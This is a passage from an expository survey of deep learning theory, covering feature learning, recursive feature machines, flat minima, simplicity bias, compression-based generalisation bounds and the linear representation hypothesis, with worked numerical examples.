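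Even when fine-tuning behaves like a regression, its columns are the gradients of a pretrained model, and their quality depends on the earlier training. Vyas and colleagues measured this by training image networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images, then using the NTK of each finished network for a kernel regression on 500 images. The regression did better the more images the network had trained on.

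## How training builds the features that the last layer uses

After training a network to predict a number, an engineer could discard the last layer, freeze the others and fit a new last layer by linear regression. In a classifier, the new layer would be a logistic regression or its multiclass version. The theory of linear models doesn't explain how training produces the features that these regressions use.

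Backpropagation gives part of the explanation. The gradient for a hidden neuron's incoming weights has the neuron's outgoing weight as a factor, so the incoming weights change slowly when the neuron has little effect on the output. The gradient for the outgoing weight has the neuron's activation as a factor, and that activation depends on the incoming weights. So each layer learns faster once the other has learned something. This feedback makes training hard to analyse, but it also occurs in networks without nonlinear activation functions, where the mathematics is much simpler.

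### Features in a network without bends

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how deep linear networks train. These networks have no nonlinear activation functions, so they can compute only what a linear regression can, but they learn it in a different order.

The analysis assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. A standard matrix factorisation then splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern and has a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

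For a single mode, a network with one hidden layer reduces to the two-weight model a × b × x. Here a is how strongly the hidden layer responds to the input pattern, and b is how strongly the output uses that response. Training is complete when ab = s. With very small steps, and time measured in units of one over the learning rate, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

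If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

In an ordinary regression, the rate would be just s − u, the remaining error. The extra factor 2u is the model's neural tangent kernel, which stays constant in lazy training but here grows as the network learns. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and slows down again as the error disappears. From a starting value u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

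u(t) = s × e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

Suppose a task has one mode of strength 4 and one of strength 1, and each starts at a thousandth of its final value:

| Time | Strength 4, share learned | Strength 1, share learned | Either mode in an ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5% | 86% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 75% | 98% |

The network takes until time 0.86 to half learn the strong mode and four times as long, until 3.45, to half learn the weak one. If both modes start at 0.001 instead, the ratio is 3.3, because the strong mode has further to grow. The regression learns both modes at the same speed.

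At time 2, the hidden layer effectively has a single feature. If the hidden layer has k neurons and there are more than k modes, the network learns only the k strongest. Simon and colleagues mention a hypothesis that learning the strongest modes first helps generalisation because the network learns the signal before the noise.

Adding layers makes the curve more abrupt. With D weight matrices, the rate is

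du/dt = D × u^(2 − 2/D) × (s − u)

and D = 1 gives the ordinary regression. For s = 1 and u = 0.001, the rate is about 1 with one matrix, 0.002 with two and 0.0003 with three. The loss can therefore stay almost flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. Even so, Saxe and colleagues found that great depth need not make training endlessly slow. With suitable starting weights and learning rates, linear networks of up to 100 layers learned MNIST in a number of steps that levelled off as depth increased.

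The exact solution requires starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves, and so did a network with an S-shaped nonlinearity on the same task. According to the paper, the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

### When learned features beat fixed ones

A network that learns its own features doesn't necessarily predict better than a regression on the original inputs. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated when learned features improve prediction in very wide linear networks after one gradient step. They compared ridge regression on one layer's activations with ridge regression on the raw inputs.

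Before the step, two inputs are as similar in every layer as they are in the raw data. The step adds this to their similarity in layer ℓ:

(step size)² × (1² + 2² + … + ℓ²) × m(x) × m(x′)

Here m(x) is the average of each training example's answer times its similarity to x. Two inputs become more alike if both resemble examples with high answers or both resemble examples with low answers. The effect is 30 times as large in the fourth layer as in the first.

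The new features multiply every prediction of the ridge regression by the same constant, which is at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks predictions towards zero, and this constant undoes some of the shrinkage but also amplifies the noise. Without a ridge penalty, the constant is exactly 1, so the learned features don't change the predictions.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. In Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. Let ψ be the number of training examples per input, which is below 1, and let q measure how well the special direction lines up with the true weights, relative to the noise. They proved that the learned features can beat every ridge regression on the raw inputs if

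(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < q < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³)

With ψ = 0.2 and γ = 10, the condition holds when q is between 0.13 and 0.48. With γ = 0.25, it holds when q is between 5.5 and 7.2, so a faint pattern in the inputs has to be much more informative about the answer to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also proved that if the special direction has no extra variance, or is unrelated to the answers, no amount of feature learning in this model beats a well-tuned ridge regression.

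### Targets that depend on a few directions

Feature learning can bring much larger gains when the right answer is a nonlinear function of a few weighted sums of the inputs, such as the cube of one weighted sum of 100 inputs. A polynomial function of this kind has the form y = g(Ux), where x is the vector of d inputs, the matrix U holds the weights of the r sums, and g is a polynomial of degree p.

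A kernel that treats all directions alike has to learn a general polynomial of degree p in d variables, which has roughly dᵖ/p! coefficients of the highest degree. Its prediction combines n similarity functions, one for each training example, so it must miss most of these coefficients if n is much smaller than their number. The number of examples it needs therefore grows like dᵖ.

A network can find the directions first and then fit a polynomial in only r variables. To see how, suppose the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, y has an average of zero and the starting weights are small. For a suitable smooth nonlinearity, a large gradient step replaces a neuron's weight vector w with roughly a multiple of Mw, where

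M = average over the training examples of y × xxᵀ

The matrix xxᵀ contains the product of every pair of inputs. If y = x₁² − 1, then with unlimited data the top-left entry of M is 2 and all the others are 0, because the products that involve irrelevant inputs average out. Multiplying any w by this matrix gives (2w₁, 0, 0, …), so a single step turns every neuron towards x₁, the only input that affects y.

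With limited data, the other entries of M contain noise. With 1,000 inputs, 100,000 examples and a random w of length 1, the first weight is typically about 0.03, so one step produces a signal of about 0.06 and noise of about 0.14. For the signal to exceed the noise after one step, the number of examples must grow in proportion to d². A second step roughly doubles the signal and shrinks the noise, making the signal more than three times as large as the noise.

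*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn such targets from about d²r + drᵖ examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training the first layer for more steps reduces this to roughly d. Apart from minor factors, no method can need fewer examples, because specifying even one direction takes d numbers. But if the first layer trains for too long, every neuron turns towards the strongest direction and the network loses the others.

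For a polynomial of degree 3 in a few directions, the three results compare as follows:

| Method | Examples needed grow like | Extra examples for ten times as many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that treats all directions alike | d³ | 1,000 times |
| Network, 2022 guarantee | d² | 100 times |
| Network, 2025 guarantee | d | 10 times |

The 2025 proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that every relevant direction shows up in M. The second assumption fails for y = x₁x₂x₃, because every entry of M averages to zero and the first step finds nothing. Squaring y before taking the average would reveal all three inputs, and the paper argues that changing the loss function can have the same effect for a large class of targets. *The Generative Leap* (2025) shows that some targets are harder, and that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about d^(k/2) examples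 to learn them, where k measures how hard the target's directions are to detect. For almost all common targets, k is at most 2.

### Recursive feature machines

A kernel regression can also learn features if a separate step adjusts its measure of similarity. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed an algorithm that does this, called the recursive feature machine:

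1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, so that all inputs count equally.
2. Fit a kernel regression in which the squared distance between x and z is (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
3. At each training example, compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the inputs. Multiply this vector by its own transpose to get a matrix, called the outer product, and average these matrices over the examples.
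4. Use the average as the new M and return to step 2.

If the first fit were the estate agent's regression, the gradient would be (2.2, −25) for every flat, and the new distance between two flats would be the difference between their predicted prices. Two flats would count as identical if one were 25 square metres larger and 2.2 kilometres further out, because the effects on the predicted price cancel. In general, the new distance magnifies differences that affect the prediction and leaves out those that don't.

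The algorithm comes from an observation about trained networks. If W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW records how strongly the layer weights each input and each pair of inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that this matrix is proportional to the average outer product of the network's gradients with respect to that layer's inputs, a claim known as the neural feature ansatz. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices.

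The recursive feature machine reproduces several behaviours of networks. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the main direction of its matrix M had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction of a trained network's first layer. The machine also shows a form of grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the model has fitted its training data. In one experiment, researchers added a small star to photographs of planes and trucks, and the star's colour revealed the label. The machine fitted the training photographs perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as M came to emphasise the star. The test accuracy of a network trained on the same photographs rose from about 80% to 99.4%.

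It can also predict well. On the 121 tables, it averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without reweighting and 79.4% for neural networks. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, repeated the comparison with the fixed kernel on 120 datasets and found a similar gap, 85.1% against 83.7%.

Linear models show what the repetition achieves. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) showed in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* that, for these models, the algorithm generalises iteratively reweighted least squares, an older statistical method. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) followed a version with a ridge penalty round by round in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*. They found that, with unlimited, equally scaled data, the first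 update finds the relevant directions and later updates only change their weights.

Suppose three directions have true strengths 4, 1 and 0.3, and the ridge penalty is 0.5. The first fit is an ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks all three by a third, to 2.67, 0.67 and 0.2. If the algorithm adds almost nothing to the weights of unused directions, further rounds eventually bring the strongest direction back up to 3.5, reduce the middle one to 0.5 and shrink the weakest to 0. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, errors do not build up even though every round reuses the same limited data.

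The recursive feature machine reweights only the original inputs, so it imitates only the first layer of a deep network. Its matrix can emphasise the pixels where glasses usually appear in a portrait, but the machine cannot build a glasses detector that works anywhere in the picture. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes an extension, Deep RFM, that alternates the reweighting with layers of random, untrained neurons. This gives it deeper features, but it still doesn't train the layers together as a network does.

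The ansatz is also only approximate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved it in special cases, such as training on a single example with the other layers fixed. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an exact alternative for networks trained with weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the gradient of the data loss exactly cancels the gradient of the weight decay term. Rearranging this equation gives a formula for WᵀW that contains the gradient of the loss multiplied by the layer's input instead of the gradient multiplied by itself.

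To make the two formulas give different results, they built a task with four inputs and the target 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost all the training examples were (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, changing x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect on the target, so the average gradients point to x₁ and x₂. But the network still needs large weights on x₃ and x₄ to fit the rare examples where they matter. The ansatz's matrix had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with the network's matrix, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula. On ordinary data the two formulas usually give similar results, which helps explain why the ansatz works. The exact formula, however, fits poorly during most of training and becomes accurate only near the end.

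### Does more feature learning mean better prediction?

Learned features can improve prediction. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs, one with its first layer frozen at random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the network that could change its first layer made far fewer errors on new photographs. In another experiment, they trained new networks on only the 2% of pixels that a trained network had weighted most, and accuracy consistently rose.

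A network whose features change more does not necessarily predict better. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) separate the strength of feature learning (how much the network's internal representations change) from the quality of the features. They measure quality by how much lower the network's test error is than the test error of kernel regression with the network's NTK.

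The experiments used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks trained on an artificial task with 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. The target in the artificial task depends on eight of the inputs and is a sum of products, such as x₇ + x₂x₇ + x₀x₂x₇, in which each product includes a new input. With more than about 1,000 examples, the networks' error on this task was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, the kernel did about as well as the networks until about 10,000 examples.

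The researchers then trained the same networks on shuffled labels. A measure of feature learning that tracks quality should distinguish these networks from the ones trained on true labels. The researchers first measured how much the NTK changes during training. This did not distinguish the networks on CIFAR-10. It did on the artificial task once there were about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference while leaving the test error largely unchanged.

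A second measure counts how many of the last layer's main feature directions are needed to account for 95% of the network's output, and it failed on both tasks. A third, based on superposition, is whether a layer devotes its dimensions to a few features. With 20,000 examples of the artificial task, the first layer showed this pattern only in the network trained on true labels. In the last layer, only the network trained on shuffled labels showed it, although that network's test loss was 6.4, compared with 0.0000002 for the network trained on true labels.

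Göring and colleagues conclude that current theories of feature learning are an insufficient basis for a theory of generalisation. If they are right, a theory could predict exactly how much a network's features will change and still not predict its test error. This is plausible, since a network also has to change its features to memorise random labels, and a network whose initial features already suit the task may predict well with little change.

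But their results don't show that feature learning is irrelevant to generalisation. They attribute the networks' large advantage over kernels to better features. And when they counted the feature directions needed to reproduce the correct answers, rather than the network's own output, the count closely followed the test error on the artificial task. This count requires knowing the correct answers for new inputs, though, and anyone who knows those can measure the test error directly.

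## Why training tends to find solutions that generalise

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, some of which predict very badly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) studied LeNet, a small image network, on telling two kinds of image apart. Their LeNet had more than 10,000 weights and at most 32 training images. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, it can classify every training image correctly while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training doesn't lead to such weights, even though they have zero training error.

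For a regression with fixed columns, mathematicians know which exact fit gradient descent selects and when that fit predicts well, but they have no equally complete result for deep networks. Most explanations of why deep networks generalise involve the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), the architecture or the data, and there is evidence that each contributes.

### Wide margins

The usual loss for a classifier never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the classifier gets every training example right. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that when the classifier is linear and a straight boundary can separate the classes, this growth leads gradient descent to converge to the maximum-margin classifier. The boundary of that classifier lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or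 the Architecture*, cite the result as an example of the optimiser's influence.

Suppose a classifier with two weights and no constant should give a positive weighted sum to both of its training examples, (1, 1) and (4, 0). With weights (3, 3), the sums are 6 and 12. The loss on an example is about e^(−sum), which gives 0.0025 for (1, 1) and 0.000006 for (4, 0). The example nearer the boundary has 400 times the loss of the other, so the next step points almost exactly along (1, 1). The imbalance increases as the weights grow, and their direction settles on (1, 1). The resulting boundary is 1.41 from the nearer example, the greatest distance possible for a line through zero.

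A wide margin helps because a new input that differs slightly from a training example still falls on the same side of the decision boundary. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists later work that extends the result to some networks. It also lists proofs that gradient descent on linear networks finds low-rank solutions, which use only a few directions.

The margin results have two weaknesses as an explanation. First, convergence is very slow, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. In the example, reaching sums of 12 takes about 400 times as many steps as reaching sums of 6, so real training stops long before the limit. Second, the argument also applies to random labels that the classifier can fit, and a wide margin on those labels doesn't help it predict new examples.

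### Flat minima

Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The batches differ, so the steps are noisy. A popular theory is that this noise moves the weights out of sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and leaves them in flat minima, where a small change has little effect on the loss.

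In the two-weight model f(x) = a × b × x, solutions that fit the data equally well can differ in sharpness. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 4, every pair of weights with ab = 4 fits exactly. At a = b = 2, raising b by 0.1 increases the slope to 4.2 and the squared error to 0.04. At a = 8, b = 0.5, the same change increases the slope to 4.8 and the squared error to 0.64. The curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, a common measure of sharpness, is 2(a² + b²), which is 16 at the first fit and 128.5 at the second.

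Large steps can keep gradient descent away from sharp minima even without noise. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the remaining distance in the steepest direction by

1 − learning rate × sharpness

With a learning rate of 0.05, this factor is 0.2 at (2, 2), so the weights settle there. At (8, 0.5) it is about −5.4, so a tiny deviation grows more than fivefold with every step. At this learning rate, the weights can settle only where the sharpness is below 40.

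*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) summarises two reasons to expect flat minima to predict well. First, an engineer can round the weights at a flat minimum without harming the fit, so the model has a shorter description. Second, changing the weights moves the boundary between classes, so if small changes leave the training loss low, the boundary probably isn't close to any training example. Fan and colleagues also found that, among networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes, those at flatter minima tended to have higher test accuracy.

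The noise seems to matter less. Wilson cites experiments in which large networks did nearly as well when every step used the full training set. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared both methods on small networks in which each weight was +1 or −1. Gradient descent on the full training set had the higher average test accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons.

### Sharp minima that predict well

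The fits (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) have very different sharpness, but both compute 4x, so they must generalise equally well. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation in 2017. In a ReLU network, an engineer can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 100 and divide the next layer's weights by 100 without changing any output. Every ReLU network that generalises well therefore has arbitrarily sharp equivalents.

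One reply is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. Raising b by 5% changes the slope to 4.2 at both fits. Another is to measure the volume of the region around each fit where the loss stays low. Moving from (2, 2) to (8, 0.5) stretches this region fourfold along a and shrinks it fourfold along b, so its area stays the same. Wilson accepts that common measures of flatness depend on scaling, but maintains that flatness is still connected to generalisation through compression and wide boundaries.

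Fan and colleagues found that flatter solutions don't always generalise better, and rescaling doesn't explain the result. They trained networks on different amounts of data, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST's 60,000 images. All of these networks fit the smallest training set, so the researchers could compare their flatness on it. They moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and recorded how far they could move them before the training loss exceeded 0.1. The network trained on the least data had the largest low-loss region and the worst test accuracy. On a small dataset, the solutions that generalise best are sharp, and gradient descent doesn't find them.

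In a different comparison, the flatter networks usually did predict better. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the resulting networks predicted worse and usually had smaller low-loss regions on the original data. So flatness helps to explain why training avoids some very bad solutions, but not why more data leads to better ones. The researchers explain the benefit of more data by arguing that it shrinks almost every low-loss region, but shrinks those of poor solutions faster. A network trained on modular arithmetic moved steadily from a flat minimum to a sharp one during grokking, the late rise in test accuracy.

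In the two-weight model, the flattest fit also has the smallest weights, since flatness and the size of the weights both depend on a² + b². However, Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues found that in networks trained near the limit of stable step sizes, the tendency towards flatness conflicts with the tendency towards small weights. The best predictions required a balance between the two, according to a summary by the Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, *Paper Deep Dive* (2026).

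### Guessing the weights

Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks need gradient descent to generalise. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training images correctly, and otherwise draws again. If each guess amounted to random labels, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion, so the training sets were small. The resulting networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by SGD.

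According to the volume hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. If so, any method of finding weights that fit would probably find ones that generalise well. The difference in volume can be enormous, because a region twice as wide in each of 10,000 directions has about 10³⁰¹⁰ times the volume.

However, Chiang's comparison matched networks with similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of their weights. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this matching, because guessing mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

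Peleg and Hein identified SGD's starting weights as a further problem. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and found 2,000 more by guessing weights. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's experiments, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The large weights produced large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanished as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, and the boundary stayed close to the training examples. Guessing did no better with smaller weights, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

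The guessed networks' accuracy of 82.8% is well above the 50% expected from chance, so the architecture contributes something. But guessing made more than four times as many errors as well-tuned SGD. When Peleg and Hein used the guessed networks as starting points for SGD, almost all improved, even though they already fitted every training image. Widening the networks improved SGD's results and margins but left the accuracy of guessing mostly unchanged.

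Sixteen images are too few to settle what happens in ordinary training. Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes, where guessing would take far too long. They used a method from statistical physics that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to accept combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the corrections it needed show how common each one is. Some runs took more than 600 hours. These are the results for the basic network on MNIST, where "typical fit" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images:

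| Training images | Typical fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |

The gap in accuracy between gradient descent and the typical fit shrinks from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues take this to mean that the architecture matters more as data increase. But the gap narrows anyway as both accuracies approach 100%, and the ratio of the typical fit's error rate to that of gradient descent is higher with 600 images than with 30. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which supports their interpretation better. The networks had weights of only +1 or −1, so neither result transfers directly to ordinary networks.

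They also object to the volume hypothesis as an explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a set of weights generalises depends on the new examples as well as the training data, so generalisation can't be a property of the weights alone. They would rather start from the fact that most settings of the weights produce simple functions, a property that researchers can define without a test set.

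### Why simple functions have more room

Redundancy is one reason for such a bias. Suppose a network has two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. If a function needs only two of the neurons, the other eight can have outgoing weights of 0. Their 24 incoming weights and biases then have no effect, so they can be set in about 280 billion ways without changing the function. If a function needs all ten neurons, none of the incoming weights and biases can be varied in this way.

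Buzaglo and colleagues used a counting argument of this kind in 2024 to prove that random fits can generalise when the weights come from a finite list. With continuous weights, an outgoing weight is almost never exactly 0. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem by showing that the function can survive small changes in all the weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can produce the right answers, and someone picks at random among all the settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs on which the larger network is noticeably wrong is at most about

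w × d × W × D / n

Doubling the width of the larger network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this limit. The proof also allows for some wrong labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly as their share grows. In one version the limit is about W times the share of wrong labels, so for a width of 100 there is no guarantee once 1% of the labels are wrong.

Random fits don't always do well, even in simple models. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct a matrix with a simple structure from a limited number of measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as these networks become wider, until it does no better than ignoring the measurements. In a linear network, each entry of the matrix is a sum of many random products. If the network is wide enough, the entries are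 nearly independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent does well on such problems, so good predictions sometimes require it. Greater depth had the opposite effect and, with suitable scaling, eventually made guess and check perfect.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the preference for simple functions directly. Their main task had seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew random weights for a network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

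There are far more complex functions than simple ones, because about 2^K functions have a description of K bits. In the standard network, each of these functions had a probability of roughly 2^(−K), so all levels of complexity were about equally likely overall. For example, there are 2⁸⁰ times as many 100-bit functions as 20-bit functions, but each is 2⁸⁰ times less likely. If the probability fell more slowly, as 2^(−K/2), the 100-bit functions together would be about a trillion times as likely as the 20-bit ones.

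Mingard and colleagues used a network with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, instead of ReLU, which let them weaken the preference for simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, networks with the weaker preference made considerably more errors. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A function chosen at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training data would, on average, get half the test inputs wrong.

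Peleg and Hein's results show that a wider range of starting weights also changes how gradient descent behaves, so the optimiser might have caused the errors instead. Mingard and colleagues addressed this with a calculation that involved no training. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that SGD found.

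Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also had higher test errors when their starting weights had a wider range, but these systems were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks generalise at all, and they expect the optimiser and feature learning to account for much of the further improvement. Peleg and Hein's results are consistent with this view, since random fits did far better than chance and SGD did far better than random fits.

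### Data that simple functions can fit

A preference for simple functions helps only if a simple function gives the right answers. All learning methods predict equally badly when their performance is averaged over every possible set of right answers. Zhang's random-label experiment also showed that how well a network generalises depends on the data.

A theorem that Wilson discusses makes the connection precise. Before seeing any data, give each possible function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. For a single function chosen in advance, the chance that its error on n training examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). Now choose a different t for each function, large enough that this chance is only δ × P(h). The chance that any function at all breaks its limit is then at most δ. If a function with a description of K bits gets the weight 2^(−K),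 solving for t gives

test error ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here the test error is the average error on new examples from the same source. The formula contains no count of parameters, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if its trained version compresses to a small file.

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the last term is:

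| What the description contains | Bits | Amount added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| A network compressed to 1,250 bytes | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Random labels for all the images | 166,096 | 1.07 |
| All 1,649,402 weights of Zhang's small Inception, at 32 bits each | 52,780,864 | 19.1 |

A network that fits every training image and compresses to 1,250 bytes therefore has a test error of at most 26%. A typical list of random labels cannot be compressed below about 3.3 bits per label, so any network that memorises one needs at least 166,096 bits. The theorem gives no useful bound on the test error of such a network, which is correct because random labels cannot be predicted from the images.

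The last row shows how much compression a useful guarantee requires. Guessing on CIFAR-10 has an error of 90%. A guarantee better than that requires a description of Inception shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per weight. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used such compression in 2022 to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

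Related theorems, called PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to a whole collection of solutions instead of one. At a flat minimum, many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. Describing the solution takes fewer bits because the description doesn't have to specify which of these settings the network uses, and this leads to a better guarantee.

Generalisation bounds need further adjustments for language models, because the tokens in a text depend on one another and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Wilson cites work from 2024 that obtained "non-vacuous" bounds for language models, including some with billions of parameters, and work from 2025 whose bounds are consistent with the measured relationship between loss, model size and the amount of training data. A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees anything better than guessing, which is a modest standard. But Wilson notes that recent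 bounds become tighter as models grow, whereas the classical limits based on capacity become looser.

### Whether a mystery remains

Wilson concludes from these results that researchers never had to rethink generalisation, because the theory behind the bounds is decades old. Wilson also argues that adding parameters can make a network more flexible and strengthen its bias towards compressible solutions. He reports that, after training and compression, larger networks can take up less memory than smaller ones.

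Wilson writes that the optimiser's implicit regularisation is "not likely to play a major role" in generalisation. This claim rests partly on Chiang's experiments, but Peleg and Hein's results count against it. In their experiment, the optimiser accounted for the difference between an error of 17.2% and one of 3.7%. Both sets of experiments are consistent with Wilson's weaker claim that networks can generalise reasonably well without the optimiser's implicit regularisation.

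Wilson answers Sterkenburg's objection that no theorem links a model's simplicity to good prediction with the compression bound. But the theorem holds for any weights P(h) chosen in advance, including weights that favour complicated functions. If someone invented a language in which a bizarre function had a short description, that function would get an equally good guarantee whenever it fitted the data. The guarantee comes from favouring a function before seeing the data and then finding that it fits. The theorem doesn't explain why the functions that people and networks both favour so often fit real data. Wilson's explanation is that real data tend to be compressible too, but this is an observation about the world that the theorem doesn't explain either.

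Critics also doubt that a bound is the right kind of explanation. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from about 2022, argues that bounds are mathematical truths and so make no predictions an experiment could refute. Researchers can still test whether networks with lower bounds have smaller generalisation gaps, and the post cites a large comparison in which many of the complexity measures used in bounds tended to be lower for networks with larger gaps. The comparison predates the tightest compression bounds, so it doesn't show that those fail too.

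The bounds are also of little use for forecasting, because computing one requires a trained network, which an engineer can simply test. If the test uses 10,000 unseen images, the inequality behind the compression bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error.

The bounds also don't explain why training produces compressible networks. Mingard's experiments suggest an answer for small networks, but Wilson calls the stronger compression bias of larger models "a fascinating open question". Wilson also lists feature learning and mode connectivity as poorly understood. Mode connectivity is the finding that if engineers train a network twice from different starting weights, a simple curve often connects the two solutions, and the training loss stays near zero all along it. The networks on the curve make different predictions for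 new inputs, so the loss landscape is more complicated than a set of separate good and bad valleys.

Unlike Wilson, Simon and colleagues favour theories that accurately predict average behaviour over theories that guarantee worst-case behaviour. For example, the formulas for kernel regression predict its test error before training, and an experiment can then test the prediction.

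## Concepts as directions in a model's activity

Researchers who study what a trained network computes often start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If this is correct, a linear regression on a hidden layer's activations can detect the concept even when a linear regression on the raw input can't.

In its usual form, the hypothesis treats the activation h at one layer and one token as a sum:

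h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

Each concept has a fixed vector v, the number x measures how strongly the concept is present, and b is a constant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) specifies that concepts combine by addition and that a stronger concept makes its vector longer without changing its direction. Under the superposition hypothesis, the sum can include more concepts than h has entries.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but none can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always say it applies to other features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one feature, one model, one layer and one dataset.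 An early example shows how much results can depend on the dataset. In GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should land near "queen". GloVe reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

People also use the word "represents" for three different claims:

- A probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Adding the concept's direction to the activations changes the model's output.
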